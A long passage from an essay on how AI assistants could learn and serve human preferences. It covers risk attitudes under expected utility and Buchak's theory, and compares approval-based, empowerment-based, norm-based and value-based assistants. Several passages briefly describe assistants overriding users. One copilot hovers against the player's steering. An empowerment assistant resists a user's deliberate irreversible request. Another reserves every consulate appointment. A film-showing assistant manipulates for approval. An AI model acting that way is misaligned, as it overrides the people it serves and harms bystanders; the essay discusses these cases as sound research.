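A building goal also leaves out what happens after the last block is placed. The user might have wanted to become a better builder, and an assistant that finishes the house for her could hinder that. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI drone-racing coach to avoid this problem by rewarding it for how well the learner could fly alone. As a result, it sometimes held back and let the learner make mistakes. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of its coaching cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches.

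Wang and colleagues don't model coaching as an assistance game, because they assume that the learner wants only to fly well now, with whatever help she can get, while the coach cares about her later skill. A learner with preferences over whole futures could care about both. Her payoff would include what she can do next year, and the coach could share that payoff. But the coach would have to learn how much later skill would make up for a crash today in her view, and she may never have thought about it.

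## Gambles between futures and attitudes to risk

The drone-racing coach couldn't know whether a particular mistake would teach the learner something or wreck the drone. Assistants are always in this position, because any action they choose could lead to any of several futures, each with some probability. An assistant that knows only how its user ranks the futures knows which one she likes best, but not how much risk of a bad one she would accept to get it.

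Suppose a dancer and a novelist have the same injury. Each will need a cane for the rest of her life unless she has an operation, which has a 60% chance of letting her walk normally and a 40% chance of leaving her in a wheelchair. Both women rank walking normally first, the cane second and the wheelchair last. The dancer couldn't perform with a cane, so to her it is only slightly better than the wheelchair. The novelist works at a desk and would barely mind the cane. An assistant should probably help the dancer book the operation and advise the novelist against it, but the assistant can't tell the two apart by their rankings, which are the same.

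### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

What separates the women is how they would choose between gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to turn such choices into numbers. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives its four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied here to lotteries. The others are continuity and independence, which for any lotteries A, B and C come to this:

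1. Continuity: if the person ranks A, B and C in that order, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
2. Independence: A is at least as good as B for her exactly when some chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, if she gets C the rest of the time in both cases.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

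EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the prizes and the p's their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

Much of the argument depends on independence. Suppose there is an even chance that the surgeon will fall ill, in which case the dancer keeps her cane whatever she has decided. If she would choose the operation knowing the surgeon would be healthy, independence requires her to sign up for it now, because the possible illness affects both choices equally.

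Continuity, which is easier to overlook, excludes the sensible-sounding policy of refusing any risk of catastrophe, however tiny, for an ordinary benefit. An assistant that followed this policy literally on someone's behalf would compare its options by their risk of catastrophe and consider the person's other wishes only when those risks were exactly equal. Completeness also requires more here, because a person must be able to rank every gamble between futures as well as the futures themselves.

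### Putting numbers on three futures

Continuity lets an assistant build the scale. The assistant sets the wheelchair at 0 and walking normally at 1, then asks what chance of success would make the operation exactly as good as the cane. If the dancer answers 20%, the cane is worth 0.2 to her, because a 20% chance of 1 and an 80% chance of 0 average 0.2. If the novelist answers 90%, the cane is worth 0.9 to her. The real operation is worth 0.6 to both of them, so the dancer should have it and the novelist shouldn't. The assistant can use the same question to place any other future that ranks between the wheelchair and walking normally.

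The differences between these numbers can be compared. For the dancer, getting from the cane to walking normally (0.8) counts four times as much as getting from the wheelchair to the cane (0.2). But each woman's scale has its own 0 and 1, so the numbers don't show that the dancer would suffer more from needing a cane than the novelist would.

Many decision theorists have refused to read the dancer's 0.2 as a measure of how strongly she feels about the cane. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned against confusing these utilities with an older idea of utility without risk, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept." On their view, the numbers only summarize her choices between gambles. Maurice Allais, an economist and the best-known critic of expected utility, thought the numbers should measure something real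 in the person's mind.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment will certainly shorten her life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The average loss from the second is 1.8 years, so if utility measures how much she values the years, expected utility theory requires her to choose it. Yet it seems reasonable to accept the certain loss of two years rather than risk losing 18. A theorist who thinks utility merely summarizes choices can allow this by counting the loss of two years as less than a tenth as bad as the loss of 18, instead of a ninth. The theory then fits her choice, but the utilities no longer measure how much she values a year.

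An assistant with one user can often ignore the dispute, since it only has to match her preferences among gambles. It can't ignore the dispute if it uses the numbers to divide benefits between two people, or to average over one person's earlier and later selves as Pettigrew proposes, because both uses treat the numbers as amounts of something. It also has a problem if no numbers fit her preferences among gambles.

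### Allais's choices

Allais described such a case in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and a person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, since an 11% chance of a million is hardly better than a 10% chance of five million. Most also prefer D to C, since D makes them rich for certain. Set the utility of $0 at zero. Preferring A to B then requires

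0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million),

and preferring D to C requires the reverse. The last column is the same within each pair, so independence says it shouldn't matter, but evidently it does. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, cite studies that found the same pattern in decisions about health care.

Even when choices about small bets fit expected utility, they can imply strange choices about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone maximizes expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. An assistant that learned its user's utility function from such small bets would give advice that is far too cautious about large ones.

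### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that expected utility leaves out part of how a person evaluates a gamble. Besides judging how valuable and how likely each outcome is, she has to decide how much weight to give to what happens if things go badly. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) summarizes a theory that represents this weighting with a risk function r. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, which is guaranteed, plus each step up in utility to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant.

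A third patient, a teacher, has the same injury and can have the same operation. The wheelchair is worth 0 to her, the cane 0.5 and walking normally 1. The operation's expected utility is 0.6, higher than the cane's 0.5. But with r(p) = p², the operation is worth only 0.6² = 0.36, so she should keep the cane. Squaring the probability means she values the operation as if two surgeons would each attempt it independently and she would be left with the worse result, which would be good only 36% of the time.

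Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a start-up with four possible results. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so by that measure he should narrowly prefer it. Squaring the probabilities lowers its value to 3.10, and taking their square roots, as someone attracted to risk might, raises it to 4.88. How good he thinks each result is, and how likely, stays the same in all three calculations.

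The theory also allows Allais's choices. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 to someone, $5 million is worth 2, and she squares probabilities. Then she prefers A (worth 0.02) to B (about 0.012), and D (exactly 1) to C (about 0.99).

Critics answer that such people change their minds in a troubling way. Suppose this woman has chosen D and then learns that her ticket is somewhere between 1 and 11. D still gives her a sure million, but C now gives her ten chances in eleven of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she wishes she had chosen C. If she learns instead that her ticket is between 12 and 100, C and D pay the same. She therefore prefers D now, even though she wouldn't prefer it after either piece of news. If an assistant locked in D at her request, she might soon ask to undo it. Buchak examines arguments of this sort and thinks none of them shows that only expected utility is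 rational. This woman at least has a reason for her choice, since D is the only gamble of the four that can't leave her with nothing.

Her theory matters to an assistant even if she is wrong about rationality, because the method for building a scale relies on expected utility. If asked what chance of success would make the operation as good as the cane, the teacher will say about 71%, since 0.71² is about 0.5. The assistant will mistake her caution about risk for contentment with the cane, and record the cane as worth 0.71 when it is worth 0.5. Suppose one new treatment offers even odds of the cane or walking normally, and another offers an 82% chance of walking normally and an 18% chance of the wheelchair. The teacher slightly prefers the second, by 0.67 to 0.63, but the assistant will rank the first higher, by 0.85 to 0.82.

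### Writing anxiety and unfairness into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can say that the outcomes in these examples include more than the tables show. Someone who passes up a certain million and ends up with nothing will regret it, so the $0 in gamble C is worse than the $0 in gamble A. If she gives the two outcomes different utilities, the contradiction disappears. The teacher might likewise count weeks of dread before the operation as part of what makes it bad.

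John Broome applies the same idea to fairness, in response to a problem the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose an aunt has one concert ticket and doesn't mind which of two children gets it, but would much rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. The toss leads either to the girl getting the ticket or to the boy getting it, and the aunt likes these outcomes equally, so the toss can't have a higher expected utility than either. Broome's answer is that getting the ticket in a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it as a favor.

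This reply fits a ranking of whole futures, which already include the draw and the dread. It is less clear that they include chances. If the coin lands heads, the boy had a chance of getting the ticket but didn't get it, and that chance isn't one of the events that followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson in which people can have preferences about chances and about what would have happened otherwise. A defender who adopts this view is no longer ranking only courses of events.

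One problem with the reply is that, without limits on redescription, any choices will fit the theory, as they did when people could rank entire journeys. A more technical problem is that the theorem requires the aunt to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives the girl "the ticket after a fair draw" for certain. But if the girl is certain to get it, there was no fair draw, so the aunt has to rank something impossible. An assistant would face this problem when building its scale. If the teacher's dread depends on the odds, changing the odds to find her point of indifference also changes the futures she is comparing.

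The reply also does not cover everyone Buchak has in mind. A person might feel no dread and expect no regret, yet still care more about securing a tolerable life than about the chance of an excellent one.

### A life lived once

An old argument for averaging is that it gives better results in the long run. Suppose the teacher faced 100 independent gambles, each with a 60% chance of winning 1, and could take a sure 0.5 instead of any of them. If she took every gamble, she would win more than the sure total of 50 about 97% of the time. Even if she squared probabilities, she would value the whole set at about 0.57 per gamble, so she should take it. Good luck in some gambles would almost certainly offset bad luck in others.

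But the teacher has the operation only once. A person likewise gets only one whole future, with no others to offset it, so the long-run argument doesn't justify averaging over futures. Philosophers now rely on that argument less than they once did, and an argument from the axioms doesn't need repetition. Someone who finds independence compelling will think the teacher should average even if she makes only one choice in her life, but anyone who doesn't find it compelling has no other strong reason to insist on averaging.

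Judging risks by their effect on a whole life still changes what a cautious person should want, because most of the gambles in a life are small and numerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of retirement savings and reproduce a hypothetical comparison from the broker Charles Schwab. In it, $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one, although the aggressive one loses up to 44% along the way. Somebody who picks the safer option every time will very probably retire poorer, which a cautious person also wants to avoid. So an assistant should apply its user's caution to her life as a whole, rather than copy the caution she shows in each small decision. It would then be fairly neutral about small bets and careful about the operation.

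### Whose attitude to risk should an assistant follow?

If a million people like the teacher ask a developer's assistant about the operation, recommending it to all of them will leave about 600,000 walking normally and 400,000 in wheelchairs. The average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 if they all keep their canes. The developer can expect overall results close to that average, but each patient gets only one result.

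Thoma sets out three views about choosing for someone else when reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including her own. On the required view, morality prescribes one attitude for such choices, perhaps neutrality or strong caution. On the deferential view, she should apply the attitude of the person affected. Thoma doesn't think anyone has yet given a conclusive argument for any of them.

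Philosophers disagree about how to choose for another person even when that person's attitude to risk is known. Buchak thinks the chooser should defer to it, and that when it is unknown she should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Luc Bovens thinks a chooser may reasonably be more cautious for others than they would be for themselves, because she doesn't want a disaster to happen while she is responsible for them. Hecht's *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (2021) argues that taking extra risks for another person is sometimes permissible, and is easiest to justify when all of that person's options are bad. If the safe choice guarantees someone a miserable life, a small chance of a decent one may be what she needs. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors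 should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about results.

Thoma thinks that whether someone acting for a person should defer to her attitude to risk depends on what that attitude is. Suppose a cautious patient would have accepted the certain loss of two years of life rather than gamble, but her doctor takes the gamble and she loses none. If her caution was only a strategy for getting more life, she has everything she wanted. If she cared about not being exposed to the risk, the doctor deprived her of something even though the gamble turned out well. The usual reasons for deferring to people's values also apply to their attitudes to risk in the second case, but may not in the first. Thoma compares an instrumental attitude to a habit of always taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping on the person's behalf doesn't have to follow.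 A person might also be cautious herself but quite like having a bolder agent.

Russell's two definitions of preference treat attitudes to risk differently. The film test covers only which life someone prefers, so an assistant that relied on it would have to get an attitude to risk from somewhere else. His later definition also covers lotteries, which makes her attitude to risk part of what she wants, so an assistant that serves her preferences has to defer to it. The payoff formula of an assistance game fits the later definition only if its numbers are derived from her choices under risk. Health economists often measure the value of a year in some state of health with questions that involve no risk, and then maximize the average. Thoma points out that this imposes risk neutrality on patients, whatever their own attitudes are. A designer who learned rewards from riskless comparisons and maximized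 their expected sum would impose it on users in the same way.

In a report funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's three views to AI agents. They imagine Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each has a 50% chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would choose the same restaurant for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

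They distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user, for instance by writing emails and arranging meetings in her name, and should copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, and its developer either sets its attitude to risk or offers users a few options, much as pension providers offer a few portfolios. Many arrangements fall in between, such as an agent that copies its user within limits. Some limits seem necessary, since a self-driving car should not imitate an owner who likes to cut across lanes at 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

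An assistant that serves someone's preferences over her whole future is much more like a proxy than a tool. The strongest reason for a developer to override her attitude to risk is that it endangers others, as the driver's does. The teacher endangers nobody else, whether she avoids the risk or takes it.

### Measuring attitudes to risk

To defer to a person's attitude to risk, the assistant has to be able to find out what it is. Experiments consistently show that most people are cautious. In one well-known set of gambles that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes. It is much harder to tell how cautious a particular person is.

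In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people six tasks that researchers use to measure attitudes to risk, all with real money at stake. The proportion who took more risks than a risk-neutral person, who maximizes average winnings, ranged from none in a task where they pumped up a virtual balloon that might burst to 79% in a card game. Only 13% fell on the same side of neutral in all six tasks, compared with about 9% if the tasks had been unrelated. People who took more risks than others in one task tended to do so in the rest, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.34. Neither allowing for measurement error and people's skill with numbers nor fitting a more flexible model of choice changed the results much.

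Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct an attitude to risk when a task requires one. The tasks were short and the sums were small, so people might be more consistent about choices they have thought about for months, such as whether to change careers or have an operation. But an assistant can't watch its user choose between many possible lives, so it would have to extrapolate from small decisions or ask about imaginary ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict actual ones.

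For some decisions this won't matter. The dancer should have the operation whether she averages or squares, since both 0.6 and 0.36 are higher than 0.2. The novelist should keep her cane even if she likes risk enough to take the square root, since the gamble then scores 0.77 and keeping the cane scores 0.9. The teacher's case is difficult because raising 0.6 to the power 1.36 gives 0.5, so any more caution than that reverses the recommendation, and no existing test could reliably show whether she is that cautious. Her assistant can tell her the odds and describe both lives, but it should leave the decision to her.

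## Proposals for assistants that do without a ranking of futures

An assistant that describes both lives to the teacher and leaves the decision to her doesn't need to know how she ranks them. Some researchers think assistants should generally work this way, and have proposed four alternatives to a ranking for an assistant to serve. The emigrant, torn between political freedom at home and material security abroad, is a good test of these proposals because she may not have a ranking. Suppose she has a month to answer a job offer abroad and asks her assistant to help her decide.

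An assistant built on the whole-future convention would try to infer which future she ranks higher. It might consider the two utility functions from before, one in which freedom counts more (10 for staying, 4 for leaving) and one in which security does (4 for staying, 10 for leaving). If her past choices make it 60% confident in the security function, leaving averages 7.6 and staying 6.4. It would question her first, since knowing the right function would guarantee her a 10. But when the month runs out, it recommends whichever future has the higher average.

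### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should follow the norms of its role, as a good human assistant does. It should admit when it doesn't know what a person prefers, and it shouldn't assume her preferences in one part of life carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed decision without taking a view on which option is best. It should let her values develop without manipulating her, and it may refuse to harm other people for her.

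Such an assistant still learns its user's preferences, but it treats them as information rather than as something to maximize. It wouldn't conclude from the emigrant's cautious pension plan that she would give up her vote for a salary. It would look up wages and rents in both countries, explain the political risks, offer to put her in touch with people who have moved, and leave the choice to her.

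This approach answers most of the objections to the convention fairly easily. The assistant can leave a preferential gap unresolved, it never has to list possible futures, and a rule such as asking before painting someone's kitchen deals directly with how an outcome comes about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers already do something similar. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer they would want for themselves. For narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary reward functions, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

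One proposal is for the people affected by an assistant to agree on the norms it should follow. It draws on contractualism, the view that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, so they might get a veto.

The main weakness is that the norms are vague and can conflict. Suppose the emigrant's elderly father depends on her, and she hasn't mentioned him. Respect for her autonomy might be a reason for the assistant not to bring him up, but respect for other people's interests is a reason to mention him. People who accept both norms could still disagree about which should take priority. Some users will also want an opinion, and an assistant that always declines to give one may not help them much.

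### Approval of the next action

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "act-based" agents, which serve a person's short-term preferences. A chess player can have preferences about her next move, keeping her bishop, winning, and living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves her preferences about the next move, and tries to choose the one she would want after thinking about it for a long time.

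One way to build such an agent is to have it predict how highly its user would rate each available action, then take the highest-rated one. The rating can be hypothetical. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the imagined rater can have powerful computers, many assistants, plenty of time and the benefit of hindsight.

The emigrant's assistant would therefore ask only what it should do this afternoon. She would probably approve if it listed things to find out before the deadline, and disapprove if it accepted the job for her. It doesn't have to predict which country she will choose. Since she is rating actions, she can also object to how it does something even when she likes the result. Her ratings change if her values do.

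Christiano thinks this approach tolerates mistakes well. Even a crude model of a person implies that she wouldn't approve of an assistant that killed or deceived her, so an assistant with a somewhat wrong model should still consult her and let her correct it. In a comment on Arbital, he reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objects to this optimism.

A more recent training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), also relies on approval of single actions. It trains a system to choose each action for the approval that action gets, ignoring any effect on later approval. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed it in an interview with Filan (2025). Suppose the assistant can start with a balanced briefing, which the emigrant would rate 8, or a glossy film about life abroad, which she would rate 5. She would rate its next action 6 after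 the briefing but 10 after the film, because the film would make her so enthusiastic. An assistant that maximized total approval would show the film, for 15 points instead of 14, while one trained with MONA would choose the briefing.

The benefit depends on how well the person judges each action. Carroll and colleagues' myopic objective led to clickbait because it counted only the immediate reward. A person who approves or disapproves of an action can take later harm into account, but only if she foresees it. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and says that users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their assistants.

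A series of steps can also settle a question the person never decided. The emigrant might approve a language course, then subletting her flat, then selling her car. Each step makes sense when she approves it, but after a year she may find she has more or less emigrated.

### Widening what a person can do

An assistant could also try to increase what its user is able to do, whatever her goals are. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure called empowerment. In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures a person can bring about by her own actions, so someone who can bring about eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

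In their first experiment, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while heavy blocks hemmed her in. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared an assistant that increased her empowerment with assistants that tried to infer her goal, running 100 trials of each. The table shows how often she reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

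| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither acted again. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block. But the grid suits the empowerment method, because blocked paths are the only problem the person has.

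Du and colleagues also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site, with an AI copilot that couldn't see the site. One version of the copilot got a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach many positions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% of the time without the bonus. The copilot's reward still included successful landings, so the study doesn't show that empowerment alone is enough. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

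*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the method work in larger environments. It measures "effective empowerment", which is how much information a person's current action carries about the future, given how she and the assistant actually behave. If she turns left or right equally often, her choice carries one bit of information when the turns lead to different rooms and none when they lead to the same room. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum on the average reward a person gets. The proof assumes that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states of the world, so it applies when the assistant knows nothing about her tastes.

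The same paper tested the method in the cooking game *Overcooked*, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In three kitchens, the new assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91, while an assistant that inferred rewards scored 60, 6.0 and 39. But an assistant that acted at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline and the results are poor evidence against assistance games in general.

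Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Routine code is predictable, so a programmer has little influence on the result when she types it. The assistant should write this part and stop where she has a real choice. To train it, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs and used a language model to find the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50% and each word has a 90% probability, the suggestion is six words long. In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer of them.

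The emigrant's choice is less like routine code, because each country gives her abilities that the other takes away. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain. Leaving out their discount for delay, the formula is

I = log₂ [C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + …],

where C(g) is the probability that she would attain goal g if she pursued it. The assistant needs a list of goals people might have, but doesn't guess which are hers.

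Suppose the list contains three political goals (voting, publishing and organizing) and four material ones (a house, medical care, savings and a good school). If she stays, she can attain each political goal for certain and each material goal with probability 0.5. The squared probabilities sum to 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 4, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she leaves, she can attain all four material goals and none of the political ones, which also gives 2 bits. If the designer then splits "publishing" into publishing books and publishing newspapers, staying rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and scores higher than leaving, although nothing about her life has changed. The result also depends on the exponent, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 because they think a few reliable abilities give someone more power than many unreliable ones. Without the exponent, staying would have scored higher even with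 the original list.

While the offer is open, she can still choose either country, so all seven original goals are within reach, which is 2.8 bits. The assistant would therefore try to keep the offer open as long as possible and would count either decision as a loss of power. "Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards" mentions the same danger for couples who want a child. Parents can go on holiday to fewer places, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason.

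The main weakness of an assistant that keeps a person's options open is that people often want to use up their options. But this approach avoids several of the objections to rankings of futures. The assistant can't be wrong about a ranking it never infers, and open options are useful to a person's later selves as well as her present one. It can also respect her wish to do things herself. Du and colleagues imagine someone in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her through, but one that increases her empowerment would clear the path so that she can walk.

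An assistant that helps one person do more can reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one simulated user's empowerment while a bystander pursued goals on the same grid. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. An assistant that reserved every free appointment at the consulate, in case the emigrant needed one, would leave none for other applicants. Heitzig and Potham's assistant takes everyone's power into account and gives more weight to people who have little.

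### Richer accounts of value

Edelman and colleagues want assistants to use "thick models of value", which represent what people care about, why they care about it, and its social meaning. These models should distinguish values such as love or responsibility from fads and addictions, capture norms that people share, and help an assistant apply old values to new situations. In one of their examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant works out that she means "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life.

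An assistant like this would ask the emigrant why freedom and security matter to her. It might learn that she wants freedom so she can keep writing a newspaper column, and security so she can pay for her daughter's schooling. It could then look for a scholarship, or for a foreign employer who would let her work from home. It would give little weight to a month of compulsively watching videos about life abroad.

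Knowing her reasons helps with several of the objections. The assistant can predict what she would care about in situations she has never considered, and it can distinguish a change of mind she would endorse from a slow drift under pressure. Edelman and colleagues add that any assistant can ask about only a few of the infinitely many comparisons, so it has to choose which ones. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, it needs to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be revealing. So even an assistant built only to learn a ranking needs some theory of what people value.

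Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of the 94 alignment papers they read never defined "value" and relied on preferences instead. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, which probably made this result more likely. They also distinguish monism, the view that everything good is good because of a single value such as pleasure, from pluralism, the view that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are each good in themselves. They associate utility functions with monism, but a pluralist can still have a complete ranking if she can always weigh one value against another.

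Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value. They complain that economists who adjust people's preferences to account for addiction or ignorance bring in outside judgments about what is good for people, but their own distinction between values and addictions requires similar judgments. They suggest relying on what most people would recognize as a legitimate value, which could work badly for someone with unusual values, such as a hermit.

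### An irreversible request

The approaches differ more sharply if the emigrant tells her assistant that she has decided to leave and asks it to renounce her citizenship, a step she can't undo.

| What the assistant serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| A ranking of whole futures | Treats her decision as strong evidence that she ranks leaving higher, and files the papers unless it suspects a mistake |
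| The norms of its role | Makes sure she knows that the step is permanent, then files the papers because the decision is hers |
| Approval of the next action | Files the papers only if it predicts that she would approve after careful thought |
| Her ability to attain many goals | Resists, and suggests moving abroad without giving up her citizenship |
| Her values and reasons | Asks how the step fits the reasons she gave earlier, and files the papers if she has an answer |

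The assistant that widens options would resist her request to give up her citizenship, even though she has said she wants to. The assistant might be right that she should keep it, but it would resist just as much if she had excellent reasons for giving it up.

### Do the proposals bring the ranking back?

A defender of the convention can reply that each proposal still depends on someone judging which futures are better, only at a different point. Someone had to choose the norm of warning people before permanent steps, presumably because people's lives go better when assistants follow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend choosing the method for combining people's judgments that best meets the standards people care about, which requires comparing the methods' results.

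The reply is strong when norms conflict, because someone then has to decide whether the father's loneliness matters more than his daughter's privacy. It is weaker when norms don't conflict, because people can agree on a norm without agreeing on which future is better. One person might hope that the emigrant stays and another that she goes, but both can insist that she hear the true odds of poverty.

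The reply for approval depends on the size of the action. If the emigrant imagines rating "accept the job" with hindsight and unlimited time, she is comparing two whole futures. If she has a preferential gap between them, she may not be able to give the assistant a definite rating even after careful thought. But she can approve of a smaller action, such as a list of questions, without comparing the futures.

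The reply works best against assistants that widen options. Splitting one goal in two was enough to turn a tie between the countries into a lead for staying, so whoever writes the list of goals partly decides which lives count as better. Ellis and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, with empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives every state of the world a number, so their assistant has a complete ranking, although not the user's. One of their axioms is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. This is a moral judgment about which futures are better, and they state it openly so that others can dispute it. Still, some abilities are useful on almost any ranking, so an assistant can help the emigrant renew her passport without a view about where she should live.

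The reply applies to richer accounts of value when no option satisfies all of a person's reasons. If a job done from home would protect the column as well as staying does, and pay for the school as well as leaving does, the assistant can recommend it without weighing the column against the school. If there is no such job, someone has to weigh them, and knowing the person's reasons doesn't determine how.

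The defender is therefore right that every assistant needs judgments of better and worse, but these judgments don't have to cover every pair of futures, just as recognizing a catastrophe didn't require a complete ordering. Local judgments become less adequate the longer an assistant works for someone, because a year of small approved steps can add up to emigration. At some point, someone has to consider where the steps are leading. The person can do this herself by comparing two or three futures when a step would be hard to undo. Her assistant then needs to recognize such steps and point them out, which it can do without knowing which future she prefers.

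## Whether there is a ranking to discover

When someone compares two futures before a step she can't undo, she may be discovering a preference she already had or forming a new one. Russell thinks she is discovering it. A viewer of the two films may not know which life she will choose, even after reading a summary of each plot. But he says there is an answer "based on who you are now", just as there is an answer to whether she will like durian. Critics think people often make up a preference as they answer.

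### The durian argument

Harriet's body and her experience of other foods may already determine how she will react to her first mouthful of durian. Russell adds that she can be wrong about what that reaction will be. She might avoid durian all her life, convinced she would hate it, and then love it when somebody slips some into her fruit salad.

Even with food, the reaction can depend on how the person comes to try it. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try It, You'll Like It*, offered bar customers two samples of beer, one with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Of the customers who didn't know about the vinegar, 59% preferred that sample, compared with 30% of those told before tasting and 52% of those told just after. So Harriet might love durian in a fruit salad and hate it after reading that it smells of sewage. There is an answer for each way she could try it, but there may be no general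 answer to whether she likes durian.

Russell leaves room for this. He says that machines will have to work back from behavior to people's underlying preferences "to the extent that they exist," and that experience can fill gaps in a person's knowledge of herself and "perhaps add definiteness" to preferences that were weak and provisional. If experience makes a preference more definite, it wasn't fully definite before. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a person's ranking already exists.

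### Older versions of the two films

Philosophers proposed something like the film test long before Russell. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and could fully imagine the results of every course of action open to him. The word "now" has the same role as Russell's "who you are now."

Sidgwick's definition of what is good for someone and Russell's definition of what she prefers both require a single answer to what she would want once she had taken in all the information. Philosophers call theories like Sidgwick's full-information accounts. They are attractive because people's actual desires often rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible.

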